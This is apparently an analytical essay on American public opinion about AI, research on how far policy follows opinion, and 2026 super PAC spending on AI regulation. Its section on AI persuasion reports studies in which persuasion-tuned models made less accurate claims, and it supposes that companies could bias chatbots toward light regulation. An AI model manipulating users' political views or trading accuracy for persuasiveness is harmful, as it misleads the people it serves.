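Chapman University asks Americans each year what they are afraid of. In April 2026, 52% of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third, and 50% feared its effect on the economy, which ranked seventh. Corrupt officials ranked first at 61%. The survey included questions specifically about AI for the first time, according to Gazzetta's Greek report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, so the high rankings can't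 show that fear of AI has grown.

The best way to measure how much AI matters to people is to ask them to choose their priorities from many issues, then repeat the question later. Navigator Research has reportedly done this and found that the share naming AI rose from 7% to 21% in a year. That is a large change for any issue, but about four in five people would still not have named AI, and a legislator would want to know whether the 21% live in competitive districts.

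### Why the answers move

Small changes in a poll's wording can double or halve the apparent fear of extinction. Three pollsters asked about extinction within a few weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026.

| Pollster | Sample | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
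| Reuters/Ipsos (CNA) | Registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | Adults | There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

One person could give all the cautious answers and still reject the last statement. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may well be somewhat concerned and agree that it could happen, but deny that the risk is high. Campaigners for a pause can accurately quote the 73% and their opponents the 33%.

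The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development that manages the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose the careful approach. Six weeks later the same polling firms asked a similar sample about the pace of AI use and included a middle answer. Six in 10 said the pace was too fast and 3 in 10 chose the middle answer. Opinion probably did not shift much in six weeks. Some people who prefer "careful" to "rapid" are content with the present pace, but they could not say so in December. Because the December question was about AI development and the later one was about its use, only an experiment that assigned the wordings at random could isolate the effect of the middle answer.

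Whether international cooperation on AI looks popular or divisive also depends on how the question is asked. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports that large majorities in both parties favor working with other nations on treaties to regulate large-scale AI. But when a Fox News poll offered acting alone as the alternative, voters split 51% to 49%, and most Republicans preferred acting alone.

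People answer these questions with limited knowledge. In March 2026, 53% of adults said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, roughly the same share as a year earlier, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Many people will offer an opinion anyway. In an experiment from around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third took a position on it. Some people may likewise answer questions about audit regimes or federal preemption of state AI laws without knowing what these are.

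In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people don't have a finished opinion on each issue. They have a mixture of considerations, many picked up from politicians and the media, and they answer survey questions from whichever come to mind. People who follow politics closely hear more political messages but also reject more of those from the other side. Zaller therefore expected attentive people to move together when party leaders agree and to split along party lines when the leaders disagree.

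Trust in AI regulation has already shifted with the party in power. In 2024, with Joe Biden in office, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said so. Neither party had learned anything about regulation itself that would explain why they moved in opposite directions, so people were probably judging whoever was in charge.

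Views on the pace of AI may be starting to divide by party too. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so. Zaller's theory would predict this wider gap, because Trump had by then spent weeks arguing against a slowdown. But the two organizations have different samples and questions, so it would take several polls by one of them to establish a trend.

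If AI becomes a bigger issue, Republicans who worry about it will not necessarily desert Trump. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people during a campaign. When an issue became prominent, voters seldom switched to the candidate who agreed with them. More often, they learned their preferred candidate's view and adopted it. But Lenz found that voters did respond to how well a government performed, especially on the economy, so an accident or a wave of layoffs caused by AI could hurt the party in power even if arguments about AI policy did not.

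Fear of AI has changed little despite the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. In October 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, roughly the same as in August 2025. In September 53% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. Perhaps the incidents confirmed what a majority already believed. They may still have made the issue more important to people, which these questions do not measure.

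Opinion did shift on one question in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The share who thought the US government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. In that time the Pentagon fought publicly with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, and the United States was at war with Iran. Both are plausible causes of the rise, and there may be others.

Polls differ on the longer-term trend. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. But Fox News found that worry rose between 2023 and December 2025, when 63% were extremely or very worried. People may have grown more comfortable with AI in business while becoming more anxious about where AI was heading.

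### An experiment in seven countries

Ordinary polls ask about one thing at a time, so they can't show what people would give up. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

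Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, chose one from each pair and rated both. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. People compared proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each. Because the features were combined at random, a difference in how often people chose safety proposals over innovation proposals must come from the safety feature.

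Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at it 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). Their preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Even the less popular options got ratings above the middle of the scale, so most people would apparently rather have a less preferred kind of regulation than none.

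A margin of 56 to 44 is much smaller than the one Fox News found, with 80% of American voters putting protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design, because pairs in which both proposals had the same aim pull the figure towards 50%. But participants also considered the proposals' other features, as people do in politics, and some chose an innovation proposal because they liked the rest of it.

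The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, the Chinese preferred national rules, and people in the other five countries favored international ones. Brazilians slightly preferred that companies regulate themselves. If only public opinion counted, the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, would be among the hardest countries to bring into an international agreement.

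People's preferences did not vary with left-right ideology, but those who saw AI as dangerous, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favored safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that elites (people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs) gave safety less priority than everyone else did and had a stronger preference for government over companies. Officials who mostly meet people like themselves may therefore underestimate how cautious the public is.

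The study is good evidence about the direction of public opinion in countries where people speak freely, but Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticize their government's approach. Since everyone in the experiment had to consider AI regulation, the study cannot show how many of them think about it outside the experiment.

### Whether elites can manufacture opinion with AI

Politicians and companies have long tried to change what voters want, usually with advertising that has a small effect on a few people. AI might be more persuasive, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections at almost no cost.

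Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues have run the largest tests of AI persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 British participants each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and good instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

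Their follow-up, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are important because people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without meaning it, but donating costs them money.

Outside an experiment, though, people can stop reading. Political campaigns have more trouble getting attention than coming up with arguments, and a better argument doesn't help if nobody reads it. Getting attention is easier for the companies that make popular chatbots, since about half of American adults now use one. These companies could in principle make their models favor light regulation of AI. There is no good evidence that any of them has, and a company caught doing it would confirm what most people already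 think of the industry. Opponents can also use the same tools.

If persuasion does become cheap, elites may prefer a divided public to one that agrees with them, Kunievsky (2025) argues in *Polarization by Design*. In his model, an elite needs majority support to choose between two policies. The policy it wants changes at random from one period to the next, perhaps because circumstances change. It gains a fixed benefit whenever it gets the policy it wants, and it can pay to change how many people support each policy. Large changes of opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones.

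To see how this result arises, suppose that the elite gains 1 unit from getting the policy it wants, and that shifting a share x of the public costs 25x². The elite will then never shift more than 20% of the public just to win one decision, since 25 × 0.2² = 1. Suppose also that 60% of the public supports the elite's current policy, and that the elite has an even chance of wanting the other policy next time.

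If the elite does nothing now, there is a 50% chance that it will have to shift 10% of the public later, at a cost of 0.25, so the expected cost is 0.125. If it instead reduces its own support to about 57% now, the cost is 0.028 immediately and an expected 0.056 later, or about 0.083 in total. It keeps its majority today and lowers the cost of changing course later. Kunievsky proves that, under his assumptions, a single elite either moves opinion closer to an even split or leaves it alone.

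Cheaper persuasion strengthens the effect. With 75% support and the original costs, the elite in the example would leave opinion alone, because shrinking such a large majority wouldn't be worth the cost. If persuasion cost half as much, the elite would reduce support to about 67%.

When two opposed elites take turns in power, better persuasion technology can make the public either more divided or more united, depending on the circumstances. An evenly divided public is easy for each elite to sway, but just as easy for the rival who governs next. Each elite therefore also has a reason to build a majority large enough to be hard to overturn.

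Kunievsky's model assumes that elites can pay to shape public opinion and works out how they would want to shape it, so it is not evidence that AI makes this possible. The citizens in the model do not argue back, talk to each other or notice that someone is manipulating them. The model also assumes that a majority of the public decides policy. Kunievsky uses "polarization" to mean an even split on a question, which need not involve hostility between the two sides.

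The assumption about changing goals may matter most for AI policy. An elite that is certain to want the same policy next year has no reason to weaken its own majority. AI companies that oppose binding rules have wanted much the same thing for years, and they start with most of the public against them. To win a majority, they would need to convert many people, which is expensive in Kunievsky's model. It would probably be cheaper to leave opinions as they are and keep AI a low priority for voters.

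## How far policy follows public opinion

A company that doesn't try to change public opinion and hopes voters will stay focused on other issues also needs officeholders to ignore the polls. The best-known study of American policy found that they largely do. Once it accounted for what affluent people and organized groups wanted, the wishes of average citizens had almost no effect on policy. Critics have since undermined much of that finding, but they haven't shown that average citizens have much influence.

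### Two routes from opinion to policy

Voters can change policy by replacing the people who make it, but their influence weakens at each step from opinion to law. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 want stricter rules for AI. Perhaps 5,000 of them care enough to vote on the issue, and 2,500 of those can tell which candidate is stricter. Half of these already support that candidate for other reasons. The other 1,250 switch sides, which moves the margin by 2,500 votes, or 2.5 percentage points. This is enough to decide a close race, but most races aren't close. The winner then has to get a bill past committees, the filibuster and the president.

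Officeholders can also change course before anyone replaces them. In a 1995 article, *Dynamic Representation*, James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson called this rational anticipation. A senator who expects to lose votes over AI may change position before the election, and the result then shows no sign that the issue mattered. This can happen even if few people follow AI policy, because the senator only has to fear that an opponent will draw attention to it. The pressure is weaker on someone who can't run again. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected to a third term, so the official who can change AI policy fastest has little personal reason to fear voters, though he may care about his party or his reputation.

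To anticipate voters' wishes, officeholders also have to know what those wishes are, and many don't. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 politicians to estimate their constituents' views. In 2014, state legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it most. One likely cause is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators in those years.

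Staff make similar mistakes. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about 100 senior congressional aides, who systematically misjudged what their constituents thought. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were less accurate, and aides tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. Neither study asked about AI, but an office that hears about it mainly from developers, or mainly from residents fighting a data center, could easily make the same kind of error.

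### What Gilens and Page measured

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied whose preferences predict what the federal government does, using 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002. National surveys had asked people whether they were for or against each change, and Gilens and his assistants checked whether the government adopted it within four years. The data contain few obscure proposals, such as a tax break for a single company, because pollsters chose proposals they thought worth asking about. That matters because, according to the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, business has the most power over issues that voters aren't watching.

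People at the median income represented average citizens, and those at the 90th percentile represented economic elites. Because surveys divide incomes into different brackets, Gilens fitted a curve to the answers in each survey to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 90th percentile corresponded to a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is comfortable but far below the wealth of a technology company's founder.

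For interest groups, they started with *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They scored each proposal with a formula:

alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups in favor and O is the number opposed. A group with only a mild preference counts as half. Because of the logarithms, each additional group on a side changes the score less than the one before. Five strong opponents and no supporters give a score of −1.79, and a sixth strong opponent lowers it only to −1.95.

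Gilens and Page then estimated how well each measure predicted whether a policy was adopted, first alone and then alongside the others. They scaled all three measures from 0 to 1.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient alone | Variance explained alone | Coefficient together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 3.1% | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 4.9% | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 2.8% | 0.56 |

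In the combined model, a proposal has about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens support it, as long as the measures of affluent support and interest-group positions stay neutral. If support among the affluent rises from 20% to 80%, the chance rises from 18% to 45%. Interest groups make a similar difference. The coefficient for business groups as a whole was nearly twice that for mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in a typical dispute. Individual groups of each kind were about equally influential.

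The collapse from 0.64 to 0.03 comes from the overlap between the two income groups' preferences. With two predictors, measured in standard deviations, the coefficient for average citizens is

b = (m − c × a) / (1 − c²)

Here m is the correlation between average citizens' support for a policy and its adoption, a is the same correlation for the affluent, and c is the correlation between the two groups' preferences. The square roots of 3.1% and 4.9% give m = 0.176 and a = 0.221, and Gilens and Page put c at 0.78. So b = (0.176 − 0.78 × 0.221) / (1 − 0.78²), or about 0.01. Swapping m and a gives 0.21 for the affluent. Both results match the standardized results in the paper, although the formula leaves out interest groups, whose positions were almost uncorrelated with either income group's preferences. Average citizens' support therefore predicts adoption about as well as it would if it had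 no effect of its own and only resembled the support of the affluent.

The result depends heavily on c. The raw correlation between the groups is 0.94, but Gilens and Page reduced it to 0.78 because they attributed part of it to survey errors that affect both groups, such as a question whose wording pushes everyone towards "yes". If c were 0.94 and nothing else changed, b would be about −0.3, as if the government did the opposite of what average citizens wanted. If c were 0.6, b would be 0.07 and the figure for the affluent would be 0.18. A proper re-estimate would also change m and a. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, thinks Gilens and Page's estimate of the shared error is almost certainly too high, and that nobody can know the true amount.

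The full model explains only 7.4% of the variance in outcomes. Models of yes-or-no outcomes often explain little of the variance, and a low figure doesn't rule out a real effect. Gilens and Page suspect that better measures of elites and interest groups would have shown more influence. But even when both the affluent and the interest groups strongly favored a change, the government adopted it only about 56% of the time, so the model omits much of what determines whether a proposal passes.

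Their data also can't show whether politicians respond to opinions that voters don't hold yet, which the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinions. A politician guesses how voters will judge a policy's results at the next election and acts on that guess. A president might ignore every poll about testing AI models and still worry about who would be blamed for an accident.

### The statistical dispute

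Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the method could easily miss real influence. He simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, and ran the same kind of analysis on it. The analysis estimated the influence of average citizens at essentially zero in over 20% of the simulations.

Gilens replied that overlapping preferences make estimates less precise without biasing them, and that the margin of error was small enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76. He also found two problems in Bashir's simulation. Bashir converted his simulated outcomes to "adopted" or "not adopted" after choosing the true coefficients, which shrank the coefficients. He then kept only about 5% of the simulated datasets, those where each predictor alone performed much as it had in the real data. By the formula above,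 this largely fixes the combined coefficient in advance. In the datasets he kept, the mean estimate of average citizens' influence was 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, that estimate was near zero in fewer than 1% of the simulations.

Gilens seems to have won this exchange, but it was only about whether chance could explain the result. If the correction for shared survey error is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, however small its margin of error. Bashir's objection to repeated questions also still holds. For example, the data include at least nine questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and each counts as a separate victory for the affluent, although the government made only one decision.

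Enns mainly criticizes a different method, which Gilens had used in earlier work and which seemed to confirm the result. Gilens looked only at proposals where support differed by more than 10 percentage points between income groups. This should make it easier to see whom policy follows, but it can also create a false pattern called Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in each part of the data disappears in the combined data.

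An invented example shows how. Each cell gives the share of proposals that pass at a given level of support among poor people.

| | 20% of the poor in favor | 50% in favor | 80% in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals the affluent like more than the poor do | 35% | 45% | None |
| Proposals the poor like more than the affluent do | None | 25% | 35% |
| All proposals, with equal numbers in each cell | 35% | 35% | 35% |

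In both rows, proposals pass more often when more poor people support them. In the combined data, poor people's support appears to make no difference, because the proposals that affluent people like more pass more often and have less support among the poor.

Gilens found a coefficient of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent among 723 proposals on which the two groups' support differed. When Enns added a variable for which group liked the proposal more, the coefficients became 0.33 and 0.31. He also simulated a world in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method still gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent.

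This doesn't show that both groups have equal influence, because their preferences are too similar for these data to separate. When Enns simulated worlds in which only one group mattered, his corrected method produced a false estimate of influence for the other group too. When he treated the public as one group, its coefficient was 3.11, compared with 2.37 for business groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is evidence that public opinion matters, but since the public includes the affluent, it doesn't show whose opinion matters.

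In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed. Proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them more than the poor do, but Enns isn't sure that this benefits the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting Medicare by $700 million. Most of the affluent opposed the cut, so a higher chance of passing it would have gone against their wishes. Enns suspects that something else, perhaps billionaires, large corporations or politicians' own views, makes these proposals more likely to pass.

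Gelman and Enns agree that people at the 90th percentile of income can't be used to represent the very rich. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn that much. Gilens and Page had defended using this group as a proxy by citing a survey in which the views of the top 2% of earners were much closer to those of the top 10% than to those of the average respondent. They inferred that the truly wealthy have more influence than their data show, which may be right but goes beyond the evidence. The problem is worse for AI policy, because the people with the most at stake include Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, and no survey of prosperous households measures what they want.

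### Who wins when income groups disagree

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) applied a simpler test to the same data, counting a group as for a proposal if a majority of its members favored it. Middle-income and affluent groups were on the same side of 1,594 proposals, or 89.6%. This fits Enns and Wlezien's finding that the general policy mood of different income groups moves largely in parallel over time.

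That left 185 disagreements, of which the affluent won 98 and the middle class 87. The gap, equal to one extra win for the affluent every two years, is small enough to be due to chance.

| Which group's majority favored the change | Proposals | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle only | 78 | 20 | 26% |
| The affluent only | 107 | 40 | 37% |

But the near tie overstates the middle-income group's influence. Most proposals fail, so whoever opposes a change usually wins, and the middle-income group was more often the one opposed. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted the same share of the proposals each one favored, the middle-income group would have won about 98 times instead of 87. The adoption rates are therefore a better comparison. They favor the affluent by 11 percentage points, though this result is based on 185 cases and is on the edge of statistical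 significance.

Of the policy changes the affluent got over the objections of the middle, 15 were conservative and 8 were liberal, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486. The poor did somewhat worse than either group, mostly because the government didn't adopt changes that they favored and the other two groups opposed. Branham and colleagues conclude that inequality between income groups is real but limited, and that small differences can accumulate over the years.

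Enns argued in 2015 that groups can disagree about a proposal and still be content with the same government. Suppose 72% of middle-income people want more school funding and 52% want a higher minimum wage, while the figures for the affluent are 60% and 40%. The groups are 12 points apart on both proposals, but school funding has more support than the minimum wage increase in each group. A government that followed only the preferences of the affluent would often do what middle-income people wanted.

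Gilens's reply, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), distinguishes influence over policy from agreement with it. He and Page had said that average citizens often win because the affluent happen to want the same thing, not that average citizens always lose. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, accepts that both groups fairly often get what they favor and that democracy by coincidence can be troubling. Gilens and Enns disagree about how much coincidence there is and whether it leaves the middle satisfied.

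For AI, Gilens's distinction may matter more than how often average citizens have gotten the policies they wanted. If they get those policies by coincidence, they will keep getting them only while they and the affluent want similar things. Their preferences might diverge if AI made investors richer and put employees out of work. But employees at the 90th income percentile do much of the white-collar work that AGI would automate, so they could side with the middle against the owners of AI companies.

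### Why demand may fall after a law passes

Even a government that follows opinion closely can make opinion look fickle. Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article, and he and Stuart Soroka developed the idea in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). Most people can't say exactly how much regulation or defense spending they want, but they can tell a pollster whether they want more or less than they have. The model writes this as

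R = P* − P

R is the demand for more policy, P* is the level of policy people prefer and P is the actual level. When R is positive, politicians have a reason to raise P. Once they do, R falls, although P* hasn't changed. In the early 1980s, for instance, many Americans wanted more military spending. Ronald Reagan increased it, and support for further increases soon dropped.

Suppose we rate the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10. In a hypothetical public, 20% of people prefer level 2, 25% level 4, 25% level 6 and 30% level 8, so the average preference is 5.3.

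| Actual strictness | Average demand for more | Want stricter rules | Want looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, before a new law | 2.3 | 80% | 20% |
| 5, after the law | 0.3 | 55% | 45% |
| 7, after a second law | −1.7 | 30% | 70% |

A law that raises the strictness of policy from 3 to 5 reduces an overwhelming majority for stricter rules to a narrow one, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. If an accident then raised everyone's preferred level by 2, demand for stricter rules would return to where it was before the law.

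The model predicts that if Congress made safety testing compulsory, fewer people would ask for more regulation afterwards. Opponents could present the drop as a backlash against the law, when in fact the law had satisfied people. Supporters of strict rules would also have less public pressure behind a second bill. The details of the first law therefore matter, because a weak law that looked strong could satisfy much of the demand for regulation.

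But if each generation of more capable AI worries people more, P* may rise as fast as Congress raises P, and demand for regulation could stay high through several laws. The thermostatic model also depends on people noticing what the government does. Soroka and Wlezien found that the public responds most clearly on issues it cares about, and less clearly when several levels of government share responsibility. American AI policy includes many technical measures and is split between Washington and the states, so the public may respond to it only weakly. For example, Trump's revocation of Biden's order should have increased demand for regulation, but most voters had probably never heard of the order.

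The accord of September 2026 could have the opposite effect. It imposes no legal duty on developers, but it might lower demand for regulation if voters think it does. Fear that AI could get out of control was about as common in October as a year earlier, but this is a poor measure of demand because people can remain just as afraid of AI while no longer thinking new rules are urgent. Researchers could test the effect better by asking the same people whether they want more regulation before and after a law passes, and whether they have heard of the law.

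### AI policies and majority opinion

In the table below, "industry" means AI developers and their suppliers, who often disagree with one another.

| Policy | Majority opinion | Industry position | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety standards | 86% in favor, even if development slows | Divided | No general federal requirement |
| Voluntary government review before release | Probably in favor, though many want more | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in favor; Musk and Zuckerberg fought an earlier draft | Adopted by executive order in June 2026 |
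| A slower pace of development | 64% think AI is developing too fast | Amodei and several rivals want a voluntary slowdown; Huang does not | No government limit on pace |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Divided over who should regulate | Many in favor; Anthropic opposed a 2025 version | Not passed by Congress |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Unclear, and probably not firm on particular chips | Nvidia against; Anthropic in favor | Loosened for the H200 in December 2025; rules on rented computing power tightened in November 2026 |
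| Limits on building data centers | 56% of voters in favor | Mostly against | No national limit |

Most Americans want compulsory AI standards, slower AI development and national limits on data centers, but they have none of these. This looks like the unresponsive government that Gilens and Page described, though it is early to draw that conclusion. In their data, even proposals that 80% of the public supported were adopted within four years only 43% of the time, and most of these AI proposals are less than four years old. All of them also require new government action, which American institutions make difficult no matter who wants it.

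The voluntary review gave the majority part of what it wanted, but this doesn't show that public opinion caused it. After the alarm over Mythos, Trump might well have signed the order regardless of the polls. It is also unclear whether public opinion caused preemption to fail, because state officials and child-safety groups fought it, and many senators had their own reasons to protect state laws.

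Timing would help to separate these explanations. If legislators changed position after opinion shifted in their districts, while colleagues who had heard the same briefings and met the same lobbyists did not, voters would be the most likely cause. Cases where the public and a united industry want opposite things would also help, but AI has few of these so far because the industry is so often split. Internal memos and emails can show what officials worried about, though officials may also cite a poll to justify a decision they had already made.

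Experiments can test more directly whether public opinion affects how legislators vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled people across New Mexico about a spending proposal before the state legislature. They sent a randomly chosen half of the state's House members the results for their districts. Those members were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Because they were chosen at random, the difference is hard to explain by anything except the poll results. It also suggests that some legislators had been voting against their constituents' wishes because they misjudged them.

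Before a vote on compulsory AI testing, researchers could send half the members of a state legislature their districts' views on AI. Any difference between how the two halves voted would measure how much knowing public opinion changed members' votes. The experiment would not measure a committee chair's power to keep the bill from coming to a vote.

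## Elections and campaign money

Even a legislator who knows what constituents think about AI may worry more about who will pay for an opponent's advertising. In 2026, people with large stakes in AI companies funded two networks of super PACs that tried to use this worry, one to keep AI regulation light and the other to make it stricter.

### How a super PAC can influence policy

Campaign donors can influence policy most directly by changing who wins. But one new ally adds only one vote in a Congress of 535 members, so donors usually want other legislators to notice the race too. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, quotes Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, who thinks the AI super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". A super PAC can also support candidates who would have won anyway and hope they remember the support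 when a bill comes up.

A super PAC can deter many legislators by spending money against only a few. Suppose 50 House members are considering sponsoring an AI safety bill, and a super PAC can afford to attack two of them. Each member then has a 4% chance of facing a campaign costing several million dollars. Members who care a lot about AI might accept that risk, but those who are nearly indifferent would probably decide not to sponsor the bill. The super PAC could lose both races and still have prevented most of the sponsorships. This assumes that attacks hurt their targets. If an attack makes its target famous and brings in donations, it could encourage other members to sponsor the bill.

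The crypto industry had already tried these methods through a super PAC called Fairshake. In 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and both lost. It also supported pro-crypto candidates in both parties. The next year Congress passed the first major federal law on cryptocurrency, with the votes of 18 Democratic senators. Trump wanted the law too, so it is hard to say how many of those senators voted for it because of Fairshake.

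*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the new AI super PACs as copies of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, and few voters cared about it, so the candidates under attack had trouble turning the attacks to their advantage. AI, however, was already unpopular in 2026, and a candidate could campaign against the people paying for the attacks. Even Fairshake did badly that year. It spent $166 million, according to NDTV Profit (2026), and Brown still returned to the Senate.

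### The two AI networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Josh Vlasto, one of the two operatives who run the network, used to be Fairshake's spokesman.

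Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. HR NEWS (2026) lists the group's aims as transparency requirements for frontier developers, export controls on advanced chips, and no federal override of state laws. Each network has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a nonprofit.

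Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave much more to Public First's nonprofit. HR NEWS reports that Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026. Scripps News (2026) reports that half of the $80 million the nonprofit had raised came from Anthropic, or $40 million. Sledge cites a July Reuters report of a $20 million gift, so Anthropic probably gave twice and the lower figure leaves out the second gift. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the money on elections. The gifts could still help the campaigns indirectly, by covering other expenses and freeing other donations for election spending.

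Donors on both sides could profit from the rules they support. Light regulation saves money for most of the companies that Andreessen and Horowitz invest in. Strict rules that resembled Anthropic's existing practices would cost it less than they would cost its rivals. These financial interests don't show that either side is insincere.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million in the second half of 2025, by its own count | $80 million, as reported by Scripps News |
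| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million, as reported by NDTV Profit | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on general-election races by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

The two networks' totals add up to at least $117 million. But Stan cites a tracker by the writer Molly White that shows only $79 million in spending by AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger total probably includes money for state races, staff and issue advertisements, none of which counts as spending on a federal candidate.

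Some of the money is hard to trace. Leading the Future moved over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network's nonprofit can also run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

Both networks concentrated on primaries. Sledge calculated from Federal Election Commission records that they had spent $50.7 million on primary races by late October, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Critics of the industry told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI.

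Another possible explanation is that campaigns persuade more voters in primaries than in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaigns' attempts to persuade voters had an average effect of zero in general elections. Campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where every candidate has the same party label. Leading the Future gave a similar reason for spending early, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It thought early money did more to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI.

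The largest exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham in the last weeks of the campaign. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

### Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on the safety of frontier AI. When Representative Jerry Nadler announced his retirement, Bores ran for his Manhattan seat, and Leading the Future made him its first target. Manhattan is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect decide who won the seat. Newsday (2026) reports that Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress.

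By every count, AI money spent supporting Bores far exceeded the roughly $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's spending for him at about $13 million, while Stan and NDTV Profit put it at $15 million. Rogelberg's figure is $19 million, but it covers all the super PACs that favor AI safety rules. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that the two networks spent $21.3 million combined, for and against Bores, which best fits the $13 million figure.

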